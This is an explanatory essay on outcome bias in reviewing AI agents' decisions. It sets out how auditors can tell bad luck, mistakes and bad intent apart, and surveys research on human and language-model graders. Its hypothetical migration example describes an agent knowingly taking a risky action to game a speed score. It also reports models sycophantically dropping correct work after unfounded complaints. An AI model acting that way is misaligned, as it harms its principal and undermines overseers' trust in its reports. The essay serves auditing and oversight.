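# Outcome bias and telling bad luck from bad intent in records of AI decisions

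## Why a bad result does not show a bad decision

Outcome bias is the error of rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. It is a constant problem for anyone who reviews the work of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A reviewer usually opens a case because something has gone wrong, such as an outage or lost files, and so starts reading about the decision with information the agent did not have at the time.

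An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A decision record is the principal's record of one decision, containing the inputs and instructions the system received, the reasoning it wrote down, the actions it took and the result. Ex ante decision quality ("ex ante" is Latin for "from before") is how good the choice was given what the system knew, or could reasonably have found out, when it chose. The result belongs in the record but should not count towards ex ante quality, because nobody knew it when the system chose.

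Decision analysts consider it elementary that a bad result does not show a bad decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that every decision is a bet and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". They add that only a clairvoyant decision maker could use the outcome by itself to improve the decision.

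### Resulting and hindsight

Poker players use the word "resulting" for judging a play by whether it won. Annie Duke, who left academic psychology for professional poker, popularized the term in *Thinking in Bets* (2018). In an interview with Nautilus, *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she contrasts poker with chess. Someone who loses at chess almost certainly made a bad move and can sensibly look for it, but someone who loses a hand of poker may have played it perfectly. An agent working on live computer systems is usually closer to the poker player, since it acts on incomplete information and much of what happens next is outside its control.

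Annie Duke's opening example is a pass that Seattle threw at the end of Super Bowl XLIX, American football's 2015 championship game. Seattle trailed New England by four points, with 26 seconds left and the ball one yard from the goal line. Nearly everyone expected the coach, Pete Carroll, to have his star runner carry it over. Carroll called a pass instead, New England intercepted it, and the next day's headlines called it the worst call in Super Bowl history. Duke suggests that the same papers would have praised it as a brilliant surprise if a receiver had caught the ball. Her website describes a similar case from three years later, when a Philadelphia coach called an equally unexpected play from the same distance against the same opponents. It worked, and most analysts thought it was brilliant.

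According to Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up*, teams had thrown 108 passes from the one-yard line that season, for 66 touchdowns and no interceptions. (Duke gives 66 as the number of attempts, apparently by mistake.) Over five years, teams lost the ball on 1.9% of passes from there and 1.5% of runs. An incomplete pass would also have stopped the clock and left Seattle time for two runs. Grantland's writer still thinks the call was bad, because New England was the worst team in the league at stopping short power runs and Seattle the second best at making them. Duke thinks it was good. Whoever is right, a dispute about a decision ought to go this way, because both argue from facts that Carroll could have had before the play and neither relies on the interception.

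Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. People easily confuse it with outcome bias, and a psychologist writing in The Conversation used the same pass to illustrate hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey distinguish the two by how knowing the result affects a reviewer's judgment. In hindsight bias, the reviewer grades the decision lower because knowing the result has changed their estimate of the odds. In outcome bias, the reviewer grades it lower because of the result itself, even though their estimate of the odds is unchanged.

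Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. One reviewer decides that the operation must have been riskier than 8% and that the surgeon should have seen it. Another accepts the 8% but still rates the surgeon lower because the patient died. The first reviewer shows hindsight bias and the second shows outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found outcome bias in raters who knew the odds, and it also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people. A risk estimate recorded before the action gives an auditor some protection against hindsight bias but much less against outcome bias, since the second reviewer never disputed the estimate.

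### Four causes of a bad result

A bad result can come from chance, from a false belief, from poor reasoning or from bad intent.

The simplest reason is chance. A choice can be sound on the information available and still have a bad result through bad luck. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic surgeon whose patient has a low chance of surviving an operation and no chance without it. The robot operates and the patient dies. Operating was still the right thing to do, even though the surgery was a cause of the death.

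*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, gives an example of harm caused by a false belief. An agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. An agent can also cause harm through poor reasoning, when it has the right facts but draws the wrong conclusion from them, for example by dropping a digit or overlooking a better option. Both are mistakes because the agent did not realise that it was causing harm.

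A system acts with bad intent when it takes an action that it knows or believes goes against what its principal wants. Shah and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they refer to the developer instead of the principal. They call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system causes harm without knowing it. They warn that their risk areas overlap and do not cover every risk.

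It matters whether a bad result came from a mistake, misalignment or bad luck, because the fixes differ. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering: more capable systems, checks on actions before they take effect, gradual deployment, and no use where the stakes are extreme. For misalignment, they add defences from computer security, which treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, limit its access and monitor it. Bad luck may need no fix. A principal who misreads the cause will spend money on the wrong fix, or improve the documentation and leave a dangerous system in place.

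### Why intent depends on the system's own beliefs

An agent can be trying to do exactly what its principal wants and still cause harm. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He has since used the narrower term "intent alignment", for instance on the podcast AXRP (2021). In his example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, even though it bought the wrong fruit. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

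Judging intent therefore requires comparing the action with what the system took the facts to be, rather than with the facts themselves. Ward and colleagues make the same point with an old philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because he had no idea who the pedestrian was. Likewise, in an audit, evidence that a system has a bad aim does not prove that a particular piece of damage came from that aim.

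It is hard to say where being wrong about what the principal wants ends and pursuing something else begins. Shah and colleagues use what they call a very expansive notion of knowing, which includes an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. An agent trained into a bias towards quick methods could count as misaligned on that reading, even if the bias never appears in its reasoning. Under the definition of bad intent above, the agent has made a mistake unless it had some understanding that its principal would object. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "believe" and "want" are contentious for AI systems, so they define intention in a way that can be tested through behaviour.

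### The migration example

Suppose an agent has to move a company's database to a new server, a job that engineers call a migration. It can use a slow method, which for simplicity carries no risk, or a fast one, which saves $200 but may cause an outage costing $5,000. The principal cares only about average cost. If *p* is the probability of an outage, the expected value of choosing the fast method, meaning its average gain or loss over many such migrations, is

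$200 − (*p* × $5,000).

The expected result is a gain of $100 at a 2% risk ($200 − $100) and a loss of $300 at a 10% risk ($200 − $500). The two methods break even at 4%.

An agent picks the fast method and the database goes down. In one of three possible histories behind this event, the agent was being scored on speed and chose the fast method to get a better score.

| | Actual risk | Risk the agent believed | Expected value at the actual risk | Expected value as the agent saw it | Verdict |
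|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 2% | 2% | +$100 | +$100 | Bad luck |
| Case two | 10% | 2% | −$300 | +$100 | Mistake |
| Case three | 10% | 10% | −$300 | −$300 | Bad intent |

In all three cases, the commands and the outage are identical, and the principal ends up $4,800 worse off. Someone who reads only the actions and the result cannot tell the cases apart and will probably give them the same grade.

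To judge case two fairly, we need to know whether the agent could reasonably have found the 10% figure. If the figure was in the log of the previous migration and the agent never looked, the decision was poor. If nobody could have known it, the decision was sound given the information available, and the false belief was itself bad luck.

A small change to case three gives an example of poor reasoning. The agent has the 10% figure but misplaces a decimal point, so it calculates the expected cost of an outage as $50 instead of $500. It knows the risk but still thinks it is saving its principal money.

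In the reverse of case two, the actual risk is 2%, but the agent believes it is 10% and takes the fast method anyway to improve its score. The bet is worth $100 to the principal on average, but the agent expects it to lose the principal $300. This is also bad intent, and an auditor who checked the choice only against the actual odds would miss it.

The agent did not want an outage in any of these histories. By Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. If the slow method were guaranteed to earn the same speed score, the agent in case three would lose its reason to prefer the fast one, so it intended the score. If the slow method were guaranteed to crash the database as well, the agent would still prefer the fast one, so the outage was a side effect.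 In their own example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car in this strict sense, but he goes ahead knowing that he will. Bad intent therefore has to cover knowing departures from the principal's wishes as well as harm that the system aimed at.

### The reckless choice that ends well

In case three, the database survives nine times in ten. Each time, the record shows that the migration finished early and saved $200, and the principal files it as a success. Probably no one looks further. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Duke gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home safely. No reasonable person takes the safe arrival as proof that driving was a good decision, but it would look like one in a log that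 recorded only arrivals.

A principal who investigates only outages will therefore review, on average, one in ten of the reckless agent's migrations and leave the other nine unreviewed. They will also review one in fifty of the migrations run by the sound agent in case one.

People who judge decisions by their results learn the wrong lesson from both bad luck and good luck. If the principal bans the fast method after the outage in case one, the ban costs an average of $100 at every later migration with the same odds. If the principal rewards the agent in case three for its quick work, it encourages a habit that loses an average of $300 each time. Duke saw the first mistake, rejecting a good decision after a bad result, in a chief executive who named firing his company's president as his worst decision of the year. Before firing him, the company had compared itself with competitors, paid for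 coaching and considered splitting the job. The search for a successor went badly, and the chief executive changed how he made decisions because of that one result.

### The order of the auditor's work

The auditor starts with the result hidden, because they cannot forget the outage once they have read about it. Preferably, a colleague has already removed the result from the record. The auditor works out what information the system had and what it could reasonably have found out, then grades the decision twice, once against the odds available at the time and once against the system's own estimate of the odds.

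If the choice passes both tests, it was sound, and a bad result was bad luck. If it passes only on the system's own beliefs, the cause is a false belief. If it fails on the system's own beliefs, the auditor has to find out whether the system realised that it was acting against its principal. If it did, it acted with bad intent. Otherwise, it reasoned poorly. This is the hardest step because the written reasoning may not show what the system realised, and the auditor may have to test how the system behaves when the situation changes. The auditor considers the result last, alongside the results of other decisions of the same kind, to check whether the odds in the record were right.

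## How results distort the judgement of human and automated raters

People rate a decision lower when they know it ended badly, even if they know the odds and agree the result should not count. Language models can make a similar error, although some recent ones hardly do.

A rater who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as evidence that the odds were poor. An experiment on outcome bias has to rule out this inference, so Baron and Hershey told their raters everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and changed only the outcome.

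### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

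The gaps were widest in cases where a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests. In one pair of cases, the average rating of the choice fell from −0.07 to −1.30 when the operation that followed failed.

Each student rated both the successful and the failed version of every case. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect of the outcome look smaller than it was. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs. Where they differed, the successful version got the higher rating almost five times as often as the failed one.

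In medical cases, raters might suspect that the doctor knew more than the text said. The third experiment removed this possibility by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Raters scored his decision from −30 to 30, with positive scores for correct decisions and negative scores for incorrect ones. On average, they gave the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. His decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

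In the fourth experiment, 29 raters read that the physician only advised on the operation and had no more information than the raters did. They also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Baron and Hershey asked them afterwards whether the outcome ought to count, and analysed only the ratings of people who said it should not. The bias was smaller but still present, at 2.9 points on the 60-point decision scale and 3.4 points on the competence scale. If reviewers treat AI agents the same way, one unlucky outage will lower both their grade for the migration and their trust in the agent's later work.

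The fifth experiment tested whether raters would favour a good result over better reasoning. Baron gave it to 111 students in his own class on decision making, each of whom saw only one version. They imagined another student choosing decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was ordinary and the other, the "mystery deck", had an unknown mix of red and black. In two of the four versions, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Because a red card suggests that the mystery deck is worth staying with and a black card suggests the opposite, the student who lost and switched had reasoned better than the one who won and switched. But the raters responded more favourably to the student who won. After two wins, 13 raters became more willing to let the student choose for them again and one became less willing.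 After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

Outcome bias may affect even people who know the odds because a death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of death as an argument against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking raters how much each argument mattered. The result changed their answers when a physician had chosen the surgery but not when the patient had, so attention can explain only part of the bias. Baron and Hershey also suspect that people overextend a rule that usually works, since bad results often do come from bad decisions. A few raters treated luck as a personal trait, including one who wrote that a good outcome shows that the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

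Reviewers are also poor judges of their own bias. Baron and Hershey questioned the last eight students in the first experiment, and seven said outcomes should not count. Four believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. An auditor's assurance that they disregarded an outage is therefore weak evidence that they did.

### The 2023 replication

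Twenty students is a very small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They preregistered the study, publishing their main hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Each participant read about only one outcome, as a reviewer of a real decision would. Before rating anything, participants had to correctly answer questions about who had made the decision, what share of patients die and whether the operation had worked.

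The decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure when the physician made it, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient did. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for physicians and 0.77 for patients, which is large. The original figures for the same case were 0.53 and 0.21, but the designs differ too much for a close comparison.

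A failure also made the raters disagree more. The standard deviation of their ratings was 0.81 after a success and 1.47 after a failure. An organisation should expect two reviewers with identical information to disagree more often about a failed case than a successful one.

Most of these participants thought they should take the outcome into account. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), they averaged 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure. They answered after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the rating they had just given. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The group is small, so the estimate is rough (*d* = 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 1.08), but it agrees with what Baron and Hershey found. If a principal simply tells reviewers to ignore results,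 many will probably disagree with the instruction, and those who agree will probably still fail to follow it.

Aiyer and colleagues used a single scenario, and no group rated the decision without learning the result. Their data cannot show how much of the gap comes from praise for good luck and how much from blame for bad luck.

### Professionals and near misses

There is less evidence about people judging work in their own field. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb (1981) in which nurses read about poor performance by other nurses. In one case, a nurse left a bed rail down. Some readers learned that the patient had fallen out of bed, and others that nothing had happened. The outcome affected how responsible readers held the nurse and how likely they thought the harm had been.

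Baron and Hershey do not count this as clear evidence of outcome bias, because a fall might suggest that the patient was confused or restless, which the nurse could have noticed, and because "responsible" can mean something other than "made a bad decision". Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Liaw and colleagues (2019) suggesting that outcome bias is weaker among senior people in medicine, so experience may help.

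Outcome bias appears in sport and finance even when results are close to random. Aiyer and colleagues cite Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it was almost no evidence of how well the strategy worked. König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) found that investment outcomes changed people's trust in the financial agents who invested for them, even when chance alone determined those outcomes. These are decisions about what to do next, so the bias affects more than answers to questionnaires.

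A near miss is a dangerous act or lapse that happens to do no harm, such as leaving a bed rail down when nobody ends up falling. Near misses are useful warnings because they expose a hazard before anyone is hurt. A reviewer who grades by results counts them as successes and overlooks the warning.

Baron and Hershey's second experiment, which used the scale from −30 to 30 with 41 raters, includes an unsound decision that ended well. A woman had a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed not to treat it immediately unless the chance was at least 20%. The physician ordered an X-ray that detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, her chance of cancer would be

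(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 17%.

No test result could have justified treatment, so the physician should not have ordered the test, which was expensive and slightly dangerous. Raters still approved of the decision, giving it 11.2 when the woman turned out to have cancer and 16.8 when she did not. They gave physicians who correctly skipped the test −9.3 and −1.0 in the same two cases. Most of the raters' error came from misunderstanding the test, but the good outcome also raised their rating of a bad decision.

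The same thing can happen with the reckless agent in case three of the migration example. Reviewers are unlikely to open the nine records in ten that end well. The experiments suggest that a reviewer who did, and knew the database had survived, would tend to grade the choice more kindly than if an outage had followed. If reviewers also react as the students did to the card player, they will give the agent more freedom each time it knowingly breaks its principal's wishes and gets lucky, until an outage occurs.

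### Judging machines by outcomes and people by intentions

Raters also seem to give harm more weight when the actor is a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) showed 5,904 people in the United States short scenarios, including accidents, biased hiring and surveillance. They randomly assigned each person to read about either human or machine actors. Their book, *How Humans Judge Machines*, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

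The claim rests on a regression, a statistical method that finds the equation which best predicts one quantity from others. Raters scored how wrong an action was (*W*), how harmful (*H*) and how intentional (*I*). The model is

*W* = *a* + *b*₁*H* + *b*₂*I* + *b*₃*HI*,

with one set of coefficients for human actors and another for machines. The last term captures harm and intention multiplied together, so it is large only when an action is both harmful and deliberate. Hidalgo explains the finding for general readers in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. If people simply preferred humans, the two equations would differ by a constant. Instead they have different slopes. For machines, wrongness rises mainly with harm, while for humans it rises mainly with the product of harm and intention.

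Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, fitted the same model to 625 people in the United Kingdom who read nine scenarios. They found the same pattern, mostly with smaller effects:

- for humans, *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- for machines, *W* = 0.199 + 0.334*H* + 0.216*I* + 0.158*HI*

With harm and intention on scales from 0 to 1, these equations predict the following wrongness scores.

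| Action | Harm | Intention | Human actor | Machine actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor accident | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Serious accident | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Serious deliberate harm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Making an accident more serious adds 0.18 to the human's score and 0.28 to the machine's. A reviewer who reacts like these raters will judge an AI agent more harshly than an engineer for the same unlucky outage. For deliberate harm, raters judge the machine slightly less harshly than the human, but the difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

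People sometimes judge humans more harshly than machines. Hidalgo and colleagues found that raters condemned humans more in scenarios about unfair treatment, mostly because they saw the human as acting more deliberately. In their version of a runaway-train dilemma, where an operator can sacrifice one miner to save four, raters gave a human repairman an average of 45 out of 100 for blame and a robot 37. Such leniency towards machines could also distort audits, because a reviewer who assumes that software cannot act intentionally may record a knowing violation as a malfunction.

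Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study judged a machine more as they judged humans when they were told it could plan and act. The average distance between the human and machine equations was 0.030 for machines described this way and 0.068 for machines described as unable to plan and act. Telling participants whether the machine could feel made no reliable difference. Reviewers may therefore pay more attention to intention as they come to see AI systems as agents that make plans, but this helps only if they judge the intention correctly. The ratings in this study measure how deliberate an action looked to someone who had read a few sentences about it.

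The slogan about outcomes and intentions also oversimplifies the data. Both intention and harm make an action seem more wrong, whether a human or a machine performs it. In the UK data, the basic model explains 51% of the variation in judgments of humans but only 27% for machines, so most of the variation for machines is unexplained. Each person rated harm, intention and wrongness together, and replacing a human with a machine changes all three ratings. The coefficients therefore show how the ratings are associated, but do not establish that harm causes the judgment of wrongness.

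Most of the scenarios also leave out the odds, so a rater who reacts to harm may be reasonably guessing that the decision-maker was careless. In one scenario that does state the odds, a tsunami threatens a town, and an official can either save half of the town for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. The official tries to save everyone and fails. The American raters were more forgiving when the official was human. That fits the book's claim, but the evidence is one short fictional scenario, given to online volunteers before today's AI agents existed.

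### Hindsight and pressure in language models

Many organisations now use language models to grade the work of other models. The evidence is mixed on whether they grade more evenly than people do. One might hope so, because a model has no career to protect and no memory of the last outage unless someone supplies it.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) summarises the earlier tests. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. The first version of their paper dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' clinical judgments shifted when the models could see a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later. Li and colleagues (2026) found that models explain failures differently depending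 on whether they are the actor or an observer, which is a reason to be cautious about letting an agent write its own incident report.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) studied a related effect, using complaints instead of results. It tested five of Google's Gemini models, which sometimes abandoned correct work after a user wrongly criticised it. In one test of reviewing software changes, they did so in 9% to 28% of cases where the work was correct, depending on the model. The rate fell to nearly zero when the agent wrote down its main claims, checks and confidence before reading the complaint. Writing the same record after reading the complaint produced very little of that improvement.

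The record did not help everywhere, and Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest model tested, did slightly worse with it when reviewing professional reports. Bui, who works at Google, borrowed the idea from Annie Duke's advice to write down a judgment before the result arrives. The experiment supports Duke's advice only by analogy, because a complaint is different from a bad outcome and may contain real information.

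### How chance gets into an agent's lessons

*Lessons from Luck* is the most direct test of how a chance failure affects a model's later decisions. Some agents review each finished task and save a written lesson for next time. If the task failed through bad luck, the lesson may be to abandon a sound method.

Nakayashiki built 256 synthetic worlds, each with a recurring office or computing task and two tools that could do it. A log showed each tool's record over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%, and both cost the same. The gap was wide enough that one more failure by the better tool could not make the worse one the better choice.

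In the first step of the experiment, a model read a scripted account of a previous run, in which an agent had used one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. Nakayashiki fixed the result in advance, so it did not depend on the quality of the choice. The model then wrote a lesson from this account, following the published instructions of ReasoningBank, a system that gives agents a memory. In the second step, a fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first in the next run.

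The note could be the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a planted order to use the worse tool without giving a reason. The experiment collected 90,084 valid answers across 11 endpoints, each a model as served by one provider.

After the better tool had failed by chance, models with the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. With an irrelevant note, they did so in 0.4%. The main measure also subtracts whatever difference the result makes without a lesson:

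(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points.

Both 0.1% figures are the rates after the better tool had succeeded. The 95% interval is 9.7 to 12.6 points. Every model had the full log, and the lesson contained no new observation about either tool.

Part of this effect may have been reasonable caution. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the half where it contained nothing about independence. Without that statement, a failure could have indicated that the better tool had a fault that was still there. The 4.2 points are the clearer evidence of error, because the statement ruled out a continuing fault.

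The lesson was harmful only alongside the reported failure. When a model read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, it chose the worse tool in 0.2% of runs. Three of Nakayashiki's examples suggest one way a lesson could lead a model to choose the worse tool. In each, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error during a run, and the model applied that advice to its first choice in a new run. Nakayashiki did not measure how common this was.

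The effect differed greatly between models, which the averages do not show. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the conditions used for the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects (4.7 and 3.1 points) that did not pass all of the planned statistical tests. The other six were clearly affected. The table shows how often each of them chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

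| Model | Standard lesson | Lesson from neutral instruction | Lesson with decision-quality note | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

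It would be hard to identify the affected models by reading their lessons. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons from chance failures but never chose it, while Grok 4.7 never named it in those lessons but still changed its choices. A model's resistance to planted orders also did not show whether lessons would affect it. Kimi K3 always ignored the order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 followed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both changed their behaviour after reading their own lessons.

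Lucky successes had no comparable effect. After the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it in 0.4% of next runs with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a faint effect, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds after reading such a lesson and in none after an irrelevant note. People in Baron and Hershey's experiments, by contrast, gave credit for good luck. This difference does not show that language models recognize near misses as luck, because the models could see the tool's poor record when choosing and were not asked to grade the earlier decision.

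The wording of the instructions may explain why failures mattered more. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to think about why the attempt failed and propose ways to prevent a repeat, which assumes that something needs fixing. Company incident reviews often start from the same assumption. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation directly, and the two cases also differed in that the scripted agent gave a reason when it chose the better tool but none when it chose the worse one.

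He tried two changes to the instructions. One added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge the decision on what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. This lowered the average rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. As with human raters, being told the right principle reduced the error without removing it. The other change used one neutral instruction for both successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate to 3.1%, but it is unclear which of the two differences helped. Neither change noticeably helped Mistral Large 4.

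The study deserves some trust because Nakayashiki published the protocol, code and worlds before the main run and released the full records afterwards. It also has serious limits. Its only author relied on language models for most of the design, programming and drafting, and no outside human reviewer has assessed it. Each model wrote one lesson per case and gave one answer per condition, and nobody has repeated the experiment. The tasks were artificial, with two tools and a clear log, and the models never ran the tool they chose. Real agents accumulate many lessons and often lack a reliable record to check them against, so the problem could be better or worse for them.

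The two remedies have a further limit. Every failure in the study was a temporary error that gave no new information about the tool. A model that has learned to ignore such failures might also ignore the first sign that a tool has really broken, and Nakayashiki did not test for that.

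## When the result is fair evidence about the decision

An auditor who knows the true odds and everything the agent knew can grade the decision without considering the result. Few auditors know this much, because logs have gaps and the agent's estimate of the risk may be wrong or missing. When an auditor lacks this information, an outage is evidence about the choice that led to it, and ignoring it would be an error.

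### How far one outage should move the auditor

Suppose the auditor in the migration example cannot tell how risky the fast method was. The agent follows one of two policies. Under the sound policy, it uses the fast method only where 2% of migrations fail, and under the unsound policy, it uses the method where 10% fail. Before looking at the result, the auditor is 90% sure that the agent follows the sound policy.

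Bayes' rule gives the change that a result should make to this figure. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90% corresponds to odds of 9:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one explanation than under the other. For an outage it is 2% ÷ 10% = 0.2, so the odds fall from 9 to 1.8, which is a probability of 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or about 64%. For a success it is 98% ÷ 90%, or about 1.09, so the odds rise only to 9.8 and the probability to about 91%.

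A success changes so little because both policies nearly always succeed. After one outage, the auditor would need to see 19 successes in a row to return to 90%.

The sound policy is still the more likely one after the outage, so an auditor who treats the outage as proof of an unsound policy is overreacting. How much the outage should lower the auditor's confidence depends on the starting estimate. If the auditor initially put the chance that the policy was sound at 50%, that estimate should fall to 17%, while an estimate of 99% should fall only to 95%. The starting estimate has to come from something other than the outage, such as the agent's design or earlier reviews. An auditor who chooses it after hearing about the outage, and then adjusts it for the outage, has counted the same evidence twice. Hindsight bias makes this easy to do without noticing, so it helps to write the estimate down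 before looking at the result.

### When the result adds nothing

A result provides no evidence about a decision when the likelihood ratio is 1. Baron and Hershey describe when this happens by sorting facts according to who knows them. Actor Information is known only to the decision maker, Judge Information only to the rater, and Joint Information to both. The result is usually Judge Information. A rater may use it as a clue to Actor Information, but it adds nothing once the rater has all of that information and knows the true odds. If the auditor knows that the agent had the correct 2% figure, an outage should not change the grade.

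The rater needs to know the true odds as well as what the agent knew. Suppose the agent and the auditor both read "2%" in a log that might be out of date. An outage makes it more likely that the log is wrong, and whoever plans the next migration should take that into account. As in case two, the rater should hold the wrong figure against the agent only if the agent could reasonably have found a better one. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone can learn about the share of red cards in a deck by drawing a few, unless they already know that the deck is ordinary and put each card back. They add that people can learn from results in this way only about a series of similar decisions, never about a single one.

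### How risky the action was and what the agent knew

An outage is evidence that the action was risky, but it is much weaker evidence about what the agent knew. For example, the auditor's 10% doubt could consist of a 6% chance that the agent wrongly believed the risk was low and a 4% chance that it knew the risk was high.

| Explanation | Chance of an outage | Before the result | After an outage | After a success |
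|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, sound choice | 2% | 90% | 64.3% | 90.7% |
| High risk, agent believed it was low | 10% | 6% | 21.4% | 5.6% |
| High risk, agent knew | 10% | 4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |

The outage more than triples the probability of bad intent, but it raises the probability of an honest mistake by the same factor, because a database with a 10% risk of failure fails one time in ten whatever the agent believes. A mistake is still one and a half times as likely as bad intent. A reviewer who looks only at the first increase could easily take it as a sign that the agent knew about the risk. Only other evidence can separate a mistake from bad intent, such as whether the agent opened the file that contained the 10% figure. The way the database failed may also help, for instance if the cause was a fault that the agent's own test had flagged.

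Baron and Hershey think judging a decision by its result is most useful when the decision maker knows far more than the rater, and especially when the decision maker has a motive to mislead. An agent that writes its own account of its reasons fits this description. An auditor with little other evidence should therefore give the outage more weight than an auditor with a full and trustworthy log.

*Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) considers when it is justified to judge a decision by its result. A reply with the same title (Lipshitz, 1995) describes the 1992 paper as criticising earlier research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. That criticism is consistent with Hershey and Baron's own experiments, in which they told raters the odds so that a bad result could not serve as a clue to those odds.

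Lipshitz objects that the criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and therefore it has rained. The matching argument would be that bad decisions tend to end badly, this one ended badly, and therefore it was probably a bad decision. That conclusion does not follow, as the 64% in the migration example shows. But the bad result does make a bad decision more probable than before, which is all an auditor needs to justify looking at the result. Lipshitz also argues that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. That seems right, but it does not solve the auditor's problem.

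### Paying by results

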